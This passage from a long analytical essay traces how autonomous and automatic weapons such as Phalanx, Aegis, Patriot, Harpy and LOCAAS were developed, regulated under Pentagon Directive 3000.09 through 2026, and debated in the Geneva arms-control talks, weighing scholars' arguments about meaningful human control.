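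This was an objection to the loss of human control, but in the passage the students quote, the people losing control are the soldiers on the side that owns the weapons. The campaigners of 2012 worried mainly about the people the weapons would attack. Chapman's point has still held up well, as the friendly-fire deaths from Patriot missiles in 2003 showed.

Most of the public argument about computers and war in those years was about missile defence. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan had announced on television the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles partly from space. Jacky recalls that SDI "received enormous attention" while Strategic Computing was running. His article on SDI's software appeared in *The Atlantic*, a national magazine, in June 1985, and that autumn *The New York Times* covered a debate on the same subject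 at MIT between four prominent computer scientists. His chapter on Strategic Computing, by contrast, came out two years later in an edited book.

Jacky does not explain why SDI attracted so much more attention than Strategic Computing, but there are several likely reasons. A president backed SDI, and it touched on the risk of nuclear war, which frightened many more people than a self-driving vehicle did. It also raised the question of whether anyone could trust a huge program that nobody could test under real conditions, which computer scientists were unusually well placed to answer. Strategic Computing was a collection of research projects, and no single failure in it would have been catastrophic.

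SDI would have needed a great deal of automation, because a defence against missiles has only minutes to work. Judging by its title, Jacky's article "The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute" put the question of whether the system would work ahead of whether a computer should be able to start a battle in space. The argument that weapons will not work loses force when some of them do. The Stanford project, written after the 1991 Gulf War, calls that war an "overwhelmingly successful tour-de-force" for semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. "Fully autonomous" was loose, because people had picked the targets for most of the guided bombs and missiles. The students had read Chapman closely, but the war had evidently impressed them more.

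### The Tomahawk that searched for ships

The armed forces had doubts of their own about some weapons. In the early 1980s the US Navy fielded the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which had little in common with the better-known land-attack Tomahawk except its name. Work writes that the crew fired it towards an enemy ship beyond the horizon, using the ship's direction and estimated distance, and that if the missile's radar found nothing on arrival, it searched the area the ship could have reached since the launch by flying a set pattern.

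The area where the target ship could be grows quickly with the missile's flight time. If the missile takes half an hour to arrive and the ship can do 30 knots, the ship may be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its last known position, a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. If the missile takes an hour, the circle is four times as large. In a busy sea, other ships might well be inside it, and nobody on the launching ship could see which one the missile found.

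The missile was arguably semi-autonomous, since the crew had a particular ship in mind. Work classes it as autonomous because it searched for a target whose position was known only roughly. Scharre and Horowitz group it with Harpy, which also searches an area for its target.

The Navy never used the missile in combat and withdrew it in the 1990s. Neither Work's history of these weapons nor Scharre and Horowitz's paper gives a reason for the withdrawal. The Soviet fleet it was built to fight had gone by then, and the Navy retired its CAPTOR mines for much the same reason. Without better evidence that captains distrusted the missile, its withdrawal cannot count as an objection to its automation.

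### LOCAAS and Tacit Rainbow

The case for an objection is stronger with the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS). According to Work, engineers developed this small flying weapon after the Gulf War to find mobile ballistic missile launchers, whose crews would fire and quickly hide. It could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles, or a larger area if a closer target left it with spare fuel. It would attack anything that matched its stored library of targets. Scharre and Horowitz describe the intended targets as tanks.

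Tests of LOCAAS were successful, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Work writes that Pentagon leaders thought the risk of attacking the wrong target was too high, especially as the search grew longer or covered more ground. A commander might know at launch that an area held only enemy vehicles, but that might no longer be true by the time the weapon found something to attack.

Work's former post gives his account some weight. But he names no official and cites no document for the decision, and he uses LOCAAS to argue that the US military will give up a promising weapon that is too risky to use. He also supports his account with a rule from the Pentagon's directive of November 2012, which came about two decades after the war that prompted the weapon. The rule may record what officials had learned from cases like LOCAAS, not their reasons for this decision.

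By his own account, cost also played a part. A data link would have let a person check the target or call off the attack, but it would have made the weapon more expensive and given the enemy something to jam. The added expense was a serious drawback for a weapon whose selling point was its low cost. LOCAAS also had rivals. The CBU-105 could already destroy groups of vehicles whose position was known, and from 2001 the United States had armed Predator drones, which could wait over an area while a crew watched on video. The Pentagon may well have concluded that it could get most of what LOCAAS offered with a person still choosing the targets. In that case, having safer alternatives would have made it easier to reject LOCAAS over worries about mistakes.

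Tacit Rainbow, an American weapon made by Northrop, did roughly the same job as Harpy. Scharre and Horowitz record that the United States never deployed it but do not say why, so there is no basis for attributing this to worries about autonomy. Washington reportedly approved Israel's sale of Harpies to China in the 1990s, which is a small reason to doubt that explanation. A government that objected in principle to drones that hunt radars would probably have hesitated over the sale, although the officials who judge exports are not the ones who choose American weapons.

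### Area, time and recall

The Tomahawk, LOCAAS and Tacit Rainbow all searched a wide area for a long time, and Scharre and Horowitz classify them as outside human control once launched. They argue that the area and duration of a search matter more than how sophisticated the sensor is. They compare Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radar signals. HARM stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so a pilot who fires it without knowing of a particular radar will almost certainly waste it. Scharre and Horowitz calculate that Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours, so soldiers can launch it without knowing of any radar. Even if the two weapons recognise the same signals, only the HARM pilot has to choose a target.

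The same reasoning explains why the Pentagon was comfortable with the CBU-105. LOCAAS could search more than 2,000 times the area one CBU-105 covers, and Work's account suggests that this difference troubled the Pentagon's leaders.

The Navy fielded CAPTOR even though it could also wait unsupervised for a long time. But CAPTOR stayed in place in deep water, whereas LOCAAS would have flown over land, where a launcher might be hidden near a village. How long a weapon searches without supervision seems to matter most when it may come across people or vehicles its commander did not expect.

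The worry Work describes became policy. The 2012 directive requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within a time that fits the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions from a person. Work stresses that the directive does not require a person in or on the loop throughout an attack. The directive would still allow a weapon like LOCAAS, provided that senior officials reviewed and approved it first.

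## How the autonomous weapons debate treated weapons already in service

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic released *Losing Humanity* on 19 November 2012. It treated Phalanx, which was already in service, as a forerunner of the weapons the two groups wanted to ban. Two days later, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which counted Phalanx as an autonomous weapon but exempted it from its new special review.

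### Forerunners and exemptions

In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and called for a treaty banning them. It described Phalanx, the land-based C-RAM and Israel's Iron Dome as automatic defences that were a step towards such weapons. It said they seemed less dangerous to civilians because they defend a fixed point and shoot at munitions. But it doubted whether people with only seconds to react could really supervise them, and it wanted further study.

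Human Rights Watch's definition of a fully autonomous weapon could have covered some weapons already in service, because it included those whose human supervisors had so little chance to intervene that they were effectively out of the loop. A Phalanx crew, with only seconds between lock-on and the first shot, might well fit that description. If Human Rights Watch had applied its definition strictly, it would have had to ask more than 20 navies to give up a gun that protects their sailors. It also could not have presented the ban as preventive, like the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which campaigners often cited as a model.

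The Pentagon's directive, which Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed, was instead meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that the operators did not intend to hit. That summer the Defense Science Board had urged the Pentagon to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to the Federation of American Scientists.

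Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon by the directive's definition, since it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires three senior officials to approve a new one before formal development begins, and senior officials to approve it again before the armed forces field it. These approvals are in addition to the usual testing and legal checks.

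Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including human-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they do not select people as targets. The Pentagon exempted these weapons because it wanted to keep defences that react to such attacks faster than people can. Phalanx, C-RAM and the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot all fit this exemption.

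Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, and the definition includes many homing weapons that find their target only after launch. Such a munition counts as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics and procedures so that its seeker will probably meet only targets they have already chosen. The label therefore depends on how soldiers use the munition as well as on how it works. A BONUS shell fired at a tank platoon that a drone has just spotted is semi-autonomous. The same shell fired into a wood on the chance that tanks are there would be hard to call anything but autonomous.

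### What the Pentagon changed in 2023

The Pentagon replaced the directive in January 2023. Scharre's annotations in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) are a good guide to the changes because he led the working group that drafted the 2012 version. The new version kept the core of the definition of an autonomous weapon and the central requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most of the changes that matter for older types of weapon concern the exemptions and the limits on use.

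| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets of exempt defensive weapons | Anything except people | "Materiel targets", which means the same |
| Where the crew must be | With the weapon | Possibly elsewhere, connected by a network |
| Supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Senior review | Exempt |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
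| Approved weapons that are later modified | Unclear | New review if the software, mission, setting or targets differ substantially |
| "Specific target group" | Undefined | Defined |
| Who can ask to waive the review in an emergency | Three officials together | Any one of several officials |

The new directive changes where the crew must be, which weakens an argument for older weapons. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz defended supervised weapons partly because the crew sat beside them. Under the directive, the Pentagon could put a supervised weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. For weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, the directive also omits the condition that they be used for local defence against urgent or massed attacks. Scharre calls the omission interesting but does not criticise it.

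Horowitz was by then a Pentagon official, and in 2022 he had been given the job of updating the directive. His and Scharre's argument for ship guns does not fully apply to the weapons covered by the new exemption. A remote operator depends on a data link, and if an enemy jams it, the operator can no longer supervise the weapon or intervene. The Pentagon still requires these weapons to be supervised and allows them to attack only equipment.

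Other changes made the policy stricter. The 2023 directive defines a specific target group as something like a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, and states that "a general class of targets" does not qualify. A weapon sent to look for tanks in general therefore cannot be classified as semi-autonomous. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the document.

Some cases remain hard. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on the legal forum Just Security, describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one, and whether the commander's original choice of target still covers whatever they hit. At 40 kilometres an hour, the tanks could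 be 13 kilometres away by then, among vehicles the commander never knew about.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons also depends on intention, since it covers weapons without any mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. On a literal reading, such a drone would not need senior review, although a change of procedure or a software setting might make it autonomous. The new directive would then require reviewers to examine it as a modified weapon.

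Outsiders cannot check how officials apply any of this. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. Four years later a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Perhaps the exemptions were so broad that no weapon needed a review, or perhaps the reviews were secret. Lawfare adds that many people, including some inside the Pentagon, wrongly believed the directive banned certain weapons, and developers who believed this may never have asked for approval.

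### The revision ordered in 2026

The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which says that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". It gave the defence secretary until 3 September to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Just Security noted in July that the update was still pending. In early December the January 2023 version was still the latest that the Pentagon was known to have issued.

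The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed. This describes a person on the loop, and the memorandum does not require a person to approve each attack. Phalanx would meet the standard about as well as any weapon that fires by itself.

A Pentagon official gave a different account that month in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying the department maintained in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when it used autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such rule. It has a category for "operator-supervised" weapons, which can attack without further input once someone has activated them, and the Pentagon has used such weapons since 1980. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to switch the weapon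 on, but the public would not learn from the statement that American forces have weapons with automatic modes.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) warned of "risks to U.S. servicemembers, allies, and partners" if the Pentagon updated the directive too quickly, and asked how it would address them if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. Such risks had a precedent in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Gallego also worried that removing people from decisions to use force would make it easier to go to war.

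Congress has mostly sought more information. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 has a section on notifying Congress of waivers of the directive, summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. A Senate bill in June 2026 would have gone further by writing some of the directive's testing rules into law and requiring reports on incidents involving autonomous weapons. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision, because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could usefully require by law that humans make decisions about force.

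### Definitions that leave old weapons out

The American definition includes Phalanx but then exempts it, while some other governments wrote definitions that never included it. The British Ministry of Defence's requirement that an autonomous system understand "higher level intent" dates from its 2011 doctrine note, which treated any system that follows programmed rules as merely automated, however complicated the system was. No weapon in service met that standard, so ministers could oppose fully autonomous weapons without giving up any existing weapon.

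In 2018, China proposed an even narrower definition at the Geneva talks, listing five features of a lethal autonomous weapon. Among them were that nobody could stop it once it had started and that it could learn and develop beyond what people expected. A Phalanx crew can switch off the gun, and a BONUS shell cannot be stopped in flight but does not learn. A government could therefore support a ban on weapons with all five features without giving up any weapon it owned.

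The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as any that can select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2016 it acknowledged that this included some weapons already in use. It argued that a broad definition allowed governments to study existing weapons and work out what made some of them acceptable. The argument has merit because armed forces have decades of records on air defences to draw on.

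The governments that set up the Geneva talks in 2013 avoided choosing between these approaches by agreeing to discuss "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". This wording left the definition open, which helped to get the talks started, but it also focused them on future weapons. A diplomat who wanted to keep a gun from 1980 off the agenda could argue that it was not an emerging technology.

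Vague terms suited the United States too. According to Just Security, its delegation explained in 2016 that "appropriate levels of human judgment" was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon's function and surroundings. A flexible standard is hard to fail, though few people would dispute that a gun shooting at missiles in the open sea needs less human judgment than a drone hunting vehicles in a town. Governments were still arguing over definitions more than ten years after the talks began.

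### The campaign's view of Phalanx and Iron Dome

In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that Human Rights Watch had helped found, wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to operate within meaningful human control. *Losing Humanity* had left that question for further study.

The statement followed from the kind of treaty the campaign now wanted. In late 2019 it had proposed a treaty covering every weapon that selects and attacks targets based on sensor readings. The treaty would ban weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control and weapons that use sensors to target people. The others could stay in service, with rules to make sure that people kept control of them.

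The campaign judged control by whether the operator understands the weapon and its surroundings, whether the weapon is predictable and can be stopped, and how far its targets, area and time of operation are limited. Phalanx does well on most of these criteria, since its target profile is narrow, its range is short, and the crew can switch it off. Iron Dome shoots at rockets in the air, and neither weapon selects people as targets.

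The campaign also considered time to think part of control, and the two weapons do less well on this measure. At sea, almost all the human judgement comes before the attack, when the captain turns on the automatic mode. In 1991, USS Jarrett's gun hit a battleship after the crew had turned on that mode. The campaign was therefore right to qualify its view with "seem", and that view is easier to defend for a ship alone at sea than for one sailing in a group.

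The campaign's position also made a treaty easier to win. Governments were unlikely to give up the defences that protect their sailors and cities, and demanding that they do so would have lost the campaign support for its main aim. Some of its leading members had learned this in the talks on cluster munitions, where they had to fight over each weapon that a government wanted to keep. Unlike the British definition, the campaign's proposal would still have covered the old weapons, so a government that used one carelessly could break the treaty's rules.

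Bode and Watts, critics of air defence systems, instead see the operators' small role as the beginning of the problem. To them, saying that Phalanx is under meaningful control could lower the standard for later weapons. The campaign could reply that its standard rules out the more worrying weapons because of their targets and the area they search. That reply is persuasive for a weapon like Harpy but weaker for Patriot, which killed three airmen in 2003 despite having limited targets and a crew on hand.

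### Whether the Geneva draft covers them

Since 2024, the group of government experts that conducts the Geneva talks has worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, has revised several times. The 2025 version essentially describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a person intervening in those tasks. The UN's public guidance uses the same three verbs, according to the legal news service Jurist.

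The description does not require a weapon to understand intent or to learn, and it is not limited to new designs. Its plain meaning covers Phalanx in automatic mode. A government that wanted to exclude the gun would probably argue that it does not "identify" targets, because its three tests do not determine what an object is or whose it is. But if matching a target profile is not identification, the rules would exempt a weapon for being crude, which would make little sense.

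Harpy is an easier case under the draft's wording, since it picks a radar and dives at it without anyone's approval. A sensor-fuzed shell such as BONUS also fits the wording, because each submunition picks the vehicle it fires at. Its defenders could answer that the gunners select the target when they aim at a particular group of vehicles, as in American policy. The answer would then depend largely on whether "target" in the draft means the group or the single vehicle.

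| Weapon | Pentagon directive of 2023 | British doctrine note of 2011 | Geneva draft of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Autonomous, exempt from senior review | Automated | Covered |
| Harpy searching by itself | Autonomous, would need senior review | Automated | Covered |
| BONUS shell | Semi-autonomous if fired at a particular group of vehicles | Automated | Probably covered |
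| Harop with an operator choosing the target | Semi-autonomous | Automated | Not covered |

A weapon that the draft covers would not necessarily be illegal. The draft takes the same two-part approach as the campaign's proposal. It would prohibit weapons that cannot be used in line with the law of war and limit the rest, for instance in what they target and in how long and how widely they operate. Phalanx could meet such limits without much change. BONUS searches a small area for a few seconds, so its users could probably meet them too if they had good information about the area. Harpy can search for hours, so it would be the hardest of the three to use within the limits.

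### The review conference of November 2026

The 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 for a periodic review conference. The UN had set 2026 as its target for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the governments that wanted the conference to order negotiations on one. Campaigners for a treaty counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

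The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block a decision. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. On 21 November the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The governments gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. They left the decision on whether it would be legally binding until after the drafting.

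The Swiss ambassador who presided, Julien Thöni, and the Swiss foreign ministry defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate for a binding treaty. The campaign complained that the mandate was diluted and would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Governments that own older weapons lost nothing at the conference. The drafters may still rewrite the description of an autonomous weapon, and owners of Harpy or sensor-fuzed shells have two years to ask for exceptions. If the group recommends a binding treaty, the United States and Russia can again withhold consent.

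## Why these weapons drew so little scrutiny

Most of these weapons had critics, but before 2012 hardly any critics objected that a machine was choosing what to attack. At least nine explanations for this are possible, and the table lists the main cases for testing them. The time listed for Phalanx assumes a missile flying at 300 metres per second. The one death listed for it occurred in October 1989, when the gun on USS El Paso fired again at a falling target drone during an exercise and its rounds hit the bridge of another American ship, USS Iwo Jima.

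| Weapon | Target and place | Time for a person to judge a target | Area and length of search | Known deaths by mistake | Official explanation | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTOR | Submarines in deep water | None after laying | One spot, for a long time | None; no use in war | None needed | The Navy withdrew most of them as the Soviet threat faded |
| Phalanx | Missiles and aircraft near ships and bases, later boats | 8 to 19 seconds | A few kilometres, while the mode is on | 1, in a 1989 exercise | Yugiri, 1996: an officer ordered fire too early | Better radar, and a camera and operator for boats |
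| Aegis | Aircraft and missiles at sea | In 1988, about four minutes before the captain decided to fire and seven before he did | Many miles, while the mode is on | 290 in 1988 | Crew error, in 1988 and 2024 | New displays and training, then repairs after 2024 |
| Patriot | Aircraft and missiles over land | About a minute in 2003 | Airspace around the battery, while the mode is on | 3 in 2003 | US: a failed transponder and broken procedures. UK: also Patriot's own criteria | Tighter permission to fire and more checks, but the automatic mode stayed |
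| BONUS and CBU-105 | Vehicles on land | None after release | 3 to 7 hectares, for seconds | None documented | None | A 2008 treaty banned the CBU-105 and spared BONUS |
| Harpy | Radars, mostly on land | None after launch | Up to 200 km away, for up to nine hours | None known; autonomous use in combat unconfirmed | None | Later models added a camera and an operator |

The deaths column is the least reliable. Governments investigate when a weapon brings down an airliner or an allied jet, but if a Skeet had hit a farmer's tractor near Kirkuk in 2003, there would probably have been no inquiry, and the witnesses might not have known what kind of weapon it was.

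### Speed, targets and places

Armed forces often argue that the speed of attacks left them no alternative to automation. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that "there's no other answer other than to leverage artificial intelligence" against today's missiles. Bode and Watts, who quote the remark, see something of a self-fulfilling prophecy in it, because the demand for faster reactions creates the pressure to automate. This criticism seems misplaced for Phalanx, since the speed of the attacking missile determines how fast the weapon must react.

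Speed explains much less about the other weapons. CAPTOR waited for submarines that move no faster than a car in town, and Harpy has hours to find a radar. Work writes that the United States developed autonomous weapons to operate where people cannot or to search wider areas, and neither reason has much to do with speed. He adds that if a person had to approve each Skeet's attack, one CBU-105 would need 40 operators. Even where speed explains why a navy wanted an automatic mode, it doesn't explain why people outside the navy said so little about it.

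A more important reason is that all six weapons are designed to detect machines. In 1997, governments banned mines triggered by people but not those triggered by vehicles. Yet machines often have people in them. CAPTOR would have killed a submarine's crew if it had worked as intended in a war, and the Skeet also fires small slugs to hit people near the vehicle. The public seems to care more about whether a sensor is designed to detect a human body than about whether the attack will kill anyone.

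Location matters for similar reasons. CAPTOR lay in deep water and Phalanx began at sea, while the abandoned LOCAAS would have searched for targets over land. But the Army later brought Phalanx ashore to protect bases in Iraq, Patriot crews in 2003 operated with many friendly aircraft overhead, and Vincennes fired into an airline corridor. Automatic modes drew little public argument as they moved into these busier places.

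Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot are mainly defensive, but CAPTOR, BONUS and Harpy are not. CAPTOR was designed to ambush submarines whether or not they were attacking anyone, BONUS hits tanks wherever they stand, and IAI built Harpy to seek out and destroy radars. A defensive purpose persuaded many campaigners to tolerate Phalanx and Iron Dome, and the Pentagon to exempt such weapons from its special review. But this happened after the debate had begun, so it cannot explain the earlier silence about Harpy. A defensive purpose also does not make a weapon safe for bystanders. The crews that shot down Flight 655 and the Tornado both believed they were defending themselves.

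### What outsiders could have known

Change often came through upgrades, which gave critics no obvious moment to object. Bode and Watts found that designers of longer-range air defences had generally automated tasks in steps. Years of upgrades had taken Patriot, for example, to more than 3.5 million lines of code by 2012. Phalanx was an exception because it had its automatic mode from the start, and Les Aspin could have objected to the principle in 1974. CAPTOR and Harpy were also new designs.

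Some information about the automation in these weapons was public. The inventor of a weapon much like CAPTOR published a patent, an engineering journal described the automation of Aegis in 1987, and IAI advertised Harpy as autonomous. Outsiders had a much harder time finding out how crews used these weapons, including how often they turned on an automatic mode. Bode and Watts warn that rules of engagement are rarely clear from public sources and change with the situation, and that crews may never use a capability their weapon has.

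Calling older weapons "automatic" helped governments keep them out of the debate over autonomous weapons once it began. Before 2012, though, there was hardly any debate, and manufacturers readily called their products autonomous.

### After the accidents

Officials mostly blamed people for the accidents, and Iran did the same in 2020. On 8 January, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, its air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran with a Russian-made Tor-M1, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian officials at first denied shooting it down. Three days later they attributed the shootdown to human error, and a Revolutionary Guards commander said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. The operator had tried and failed to reach his superiors for permission, and had about ten seconds to decide.

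If an operator is at fault, the usual remedies are punishment and training, and the weapon stays in service. Bode and Watts argue that officials find it more acceptable to blame imperfect people than to examine the automation. Bode and Watts also attribute more of the mistake about Flight 655's height to the computer than the Navy's investigators did. Captain Rogers did not know that Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a US Navy A-6 landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number could have got the height of the A-6, which really was descending.

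Officials sometimes blamed the equipment too, but that did not lead to a debate about automation either. The British inquiry into the Tornado listed Patriot's overly broad criteria among the causes, and GAO's auditors blamed the Phalanx radar in 1974. Such findings usually led to changes in the crew's training or repairs to the machine. Engineers could repair a radar that locked on to islands, but whether a radar should pick targets at all had no technical answer, and nobody was responsible for raising the question.

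These weapons have also killed many civilians. On 17 July 2014, a Soviet-designed Buk missile fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists in eastern Ukraine destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, killing 298 people. Together with the attacks on Iran Air 655 and the Ukrainian airliner, the death toll is 764. Land mines did far more harm, killing or maiming hundreds of people every week according to the Ottawa treaty. A campaign could therefore present mines as a constant emergency, whereas the attacks on airliners were years apart and involved different weapons and governments.

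After each attack, people argued mainly about which government was responsible. That was a reasonable priority for the victims' families, but it left little room for questions about automation. In the case of Flight 17, nobody has publicly established how much the Buk did by itself. Flight 655 did bring scrutiny to how people and machines work together, and it led the US Navy to redesign parts of the Aegis displays, but it did not start a public argument about whether machines should select targets.

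None of the nine explanations covers every case, and they leave out that critics usually had an easier complaint to make than an objection to machines selecting targets. Aspin could object to the price of Phalanx, campaigners to the duds left by cluster munitions, and Washington to China having Harpies. These complaints were easier to prove, and each had an obvious remedy.

### Norms that grow out of practice

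Ingvild Bode, Hendrik Huelss and Tom Watts, who study international relations, are more interested in what the silence produced than in why people kept quiet. Scholars have usually explained new norms by public argument, as with land mines, where campaigners persuaded governments and governments negotiated. Bode and Huelss (2018) argue in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that norms also grow out of practice, the regular ways people design, test, train with and use weapons.

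They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works well or efficiently. They argue that, over time, a procedural norm can come to define what a fundamental norm requires. Suppose governments agree that people must control the use of force. If air defence crews have for decades had ten seconds to approve a shot, officials may come to treat ten seconds as normal control without anyone having argued that it is enough.

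Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, distinguishes unspoken norms from customary international law. A custom becomes law when states follow it widely and consistently in the belief that the law requires it. An unspoken norm can form without that belief, and much of the practice behind it takes place out of public view. Such a norm can still create a "new normality" that affects how governments interpret the law.

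According to *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, a report by Bode's research group on the EU's research website CORDIS covering work up to January 2025, governments responded to the start of the public debate in one of three ways. They ignored existing weapons, held that the human operators put them outside the debate, or praised them as best practice. Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, came close to the second position in November 2014. He told Parliament that in British operations a person assessed every target and authorised every weapon release, and that a person also found the targets except in a few defensive systems such as Phalanx. His claim that a person assessed every target is true of Phalanx in automatic mode only if switching on that mode counts as assessing the target.

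The Pentagon's 2012 directive is probably the best evidence for the theory. It exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review, turning some 30 years of practice into written policy. Officials who disagreed with the practice could have used the directive to question it.

Other cases fit the theory less well because practice moved towards more human control. IAI gave Harop an operator, and after the 2003 shootdowns the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission. The Aegis operators Montgomery interviewed believed that the commanding officer should decide whether to use lethal force. Congress also took a position well before 2012. According to Bode and Watts, US law has since 1987 allowed ballistic missile defences to fire only by "affirmative human decision", although Hawley found that the rule had little effect.

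An unspoken norm is also difficult to detect. It is hard to tell from crews' behaviour alone whether they think it is appropriate or merely lack the time, money or authority to act differently. Hawley's remark that officials were satisfied with "a warm body" at the controls helps because it describes what officials accepted, but the theory needs more testimony of that kind.

### The 2021 study

Bode and Watts's study of air defences, *Meaning-less Human Control*, is the main empirical work on the theory as it applies to older weapons. They catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 states have used, drawing on manufacturers' publicity, defence ministries, think tanks and the press. Since they could not observe human control directly, they used two proxies, how fast a system reacts in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once. Several close-in systems, including Goalkeeper and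 the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Russia's longer-range S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once.

Bode and Watts then examined five failures involving four systems: Aegis in 1988, the Buk in 2014, the Tor-M1 in 2020, and Patriot twice in 2003. They found similar difficulties in each. Operators had little time, an incomplete picture of the situation, and often a poor understanding of what their system could get wrong. They conclude that control under these conditions is "meaningless" because operators can't really deliberate and because automation has reduced their role over the years. For control to be meaningful, they argue, operators need to understand how the system picks targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question what the machine proposes.

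The catalogue is good evidence that automatic modes are common and leave people very little time. It is weaker evidence of how the weapons are used in service. Manufacturers may exaggerate, and some governments publish almost nothing, so Bode and Watts ask readers to treat the entries as indicative. A reaction time of six seconds describes what the machine can do, and a crew may have much more time if it spots the target early or keeps the system in manual mode.

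It is unclear whether automation caused the five failures. Rogers turned a key before Aegis fired. Bode and Watts think the Tor-M1 was probably in manual mode, because an airliner would not have matched the system's criteria for a cruise missile. They also suggest that the same problems explain the loss of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, but a Soviet fighter pilot shot down that airliner. If a pilot can make a similar mistake, fear and poor information may matter more than automation.

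The study comes close to testing the effect of Aegis by comparing Vincennes with the frigate USS Sides, which did not have Aegis but received the same radar data over a data link on the day of the Flight 655 disaster. The captain of Sides held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter, and his specialists identified the airliner's civilian code at almost the moment Vincennes launched its missiles. The simpler system may have left people freer to think. But Vincennes was also in a gunfight, and its captain had chosen to be there, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of Aegis from that of the battle.

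### Work's case that use has earned trust

Work argues more simply that there was little to be alarmed about. He says weapons with autonomous functions "have been used safely and reliably in combat for eight decades", starting with the Fido torpedo in 1943.

Work compares guided weapons with the weapons they replaced. Half of the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their target, so commanders sent up to 1,000 bombers at a time and accepted that many civilians would die. Guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less, so armed forces can use fewer of them, with smaller warheads. According to an analysis Work cites, mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and people made most of the mistakes. He thinks better automation might have saved Flight 655, because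 the commanders on Vincennes were overloaded.

This is a serious argument, and anyone who objects to a sensor choosing among vehicles should explain why an unguided barrage on the same field would be better. American forces have also been cautious, limiting autonomous weapons to particular classes of target and restricting where and how long they could search.

The eight decades are a less convincing part of the case. Most of the weapons in Work's history, such as Fido, heat-seeking missiles and laser-guided bombs, attack a target that a person has chosen, and he calls them semi-autonomous himself. Of the autonomous weapons he describes, CAPTOR and the Tomahawk anti-ship missile never saw combat and LOCAAS never entered service, which leaves Patriot and Aegis. Aegis crews normally keep a person in the loop, so most of the combat record comes from Patriot. Work's main text does not discuss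 the airmen Patriot killed in 2003. Long experience with guided weapons may justify trust in guidance, but it is much weaker evidence about letting a machine decide what to attack.

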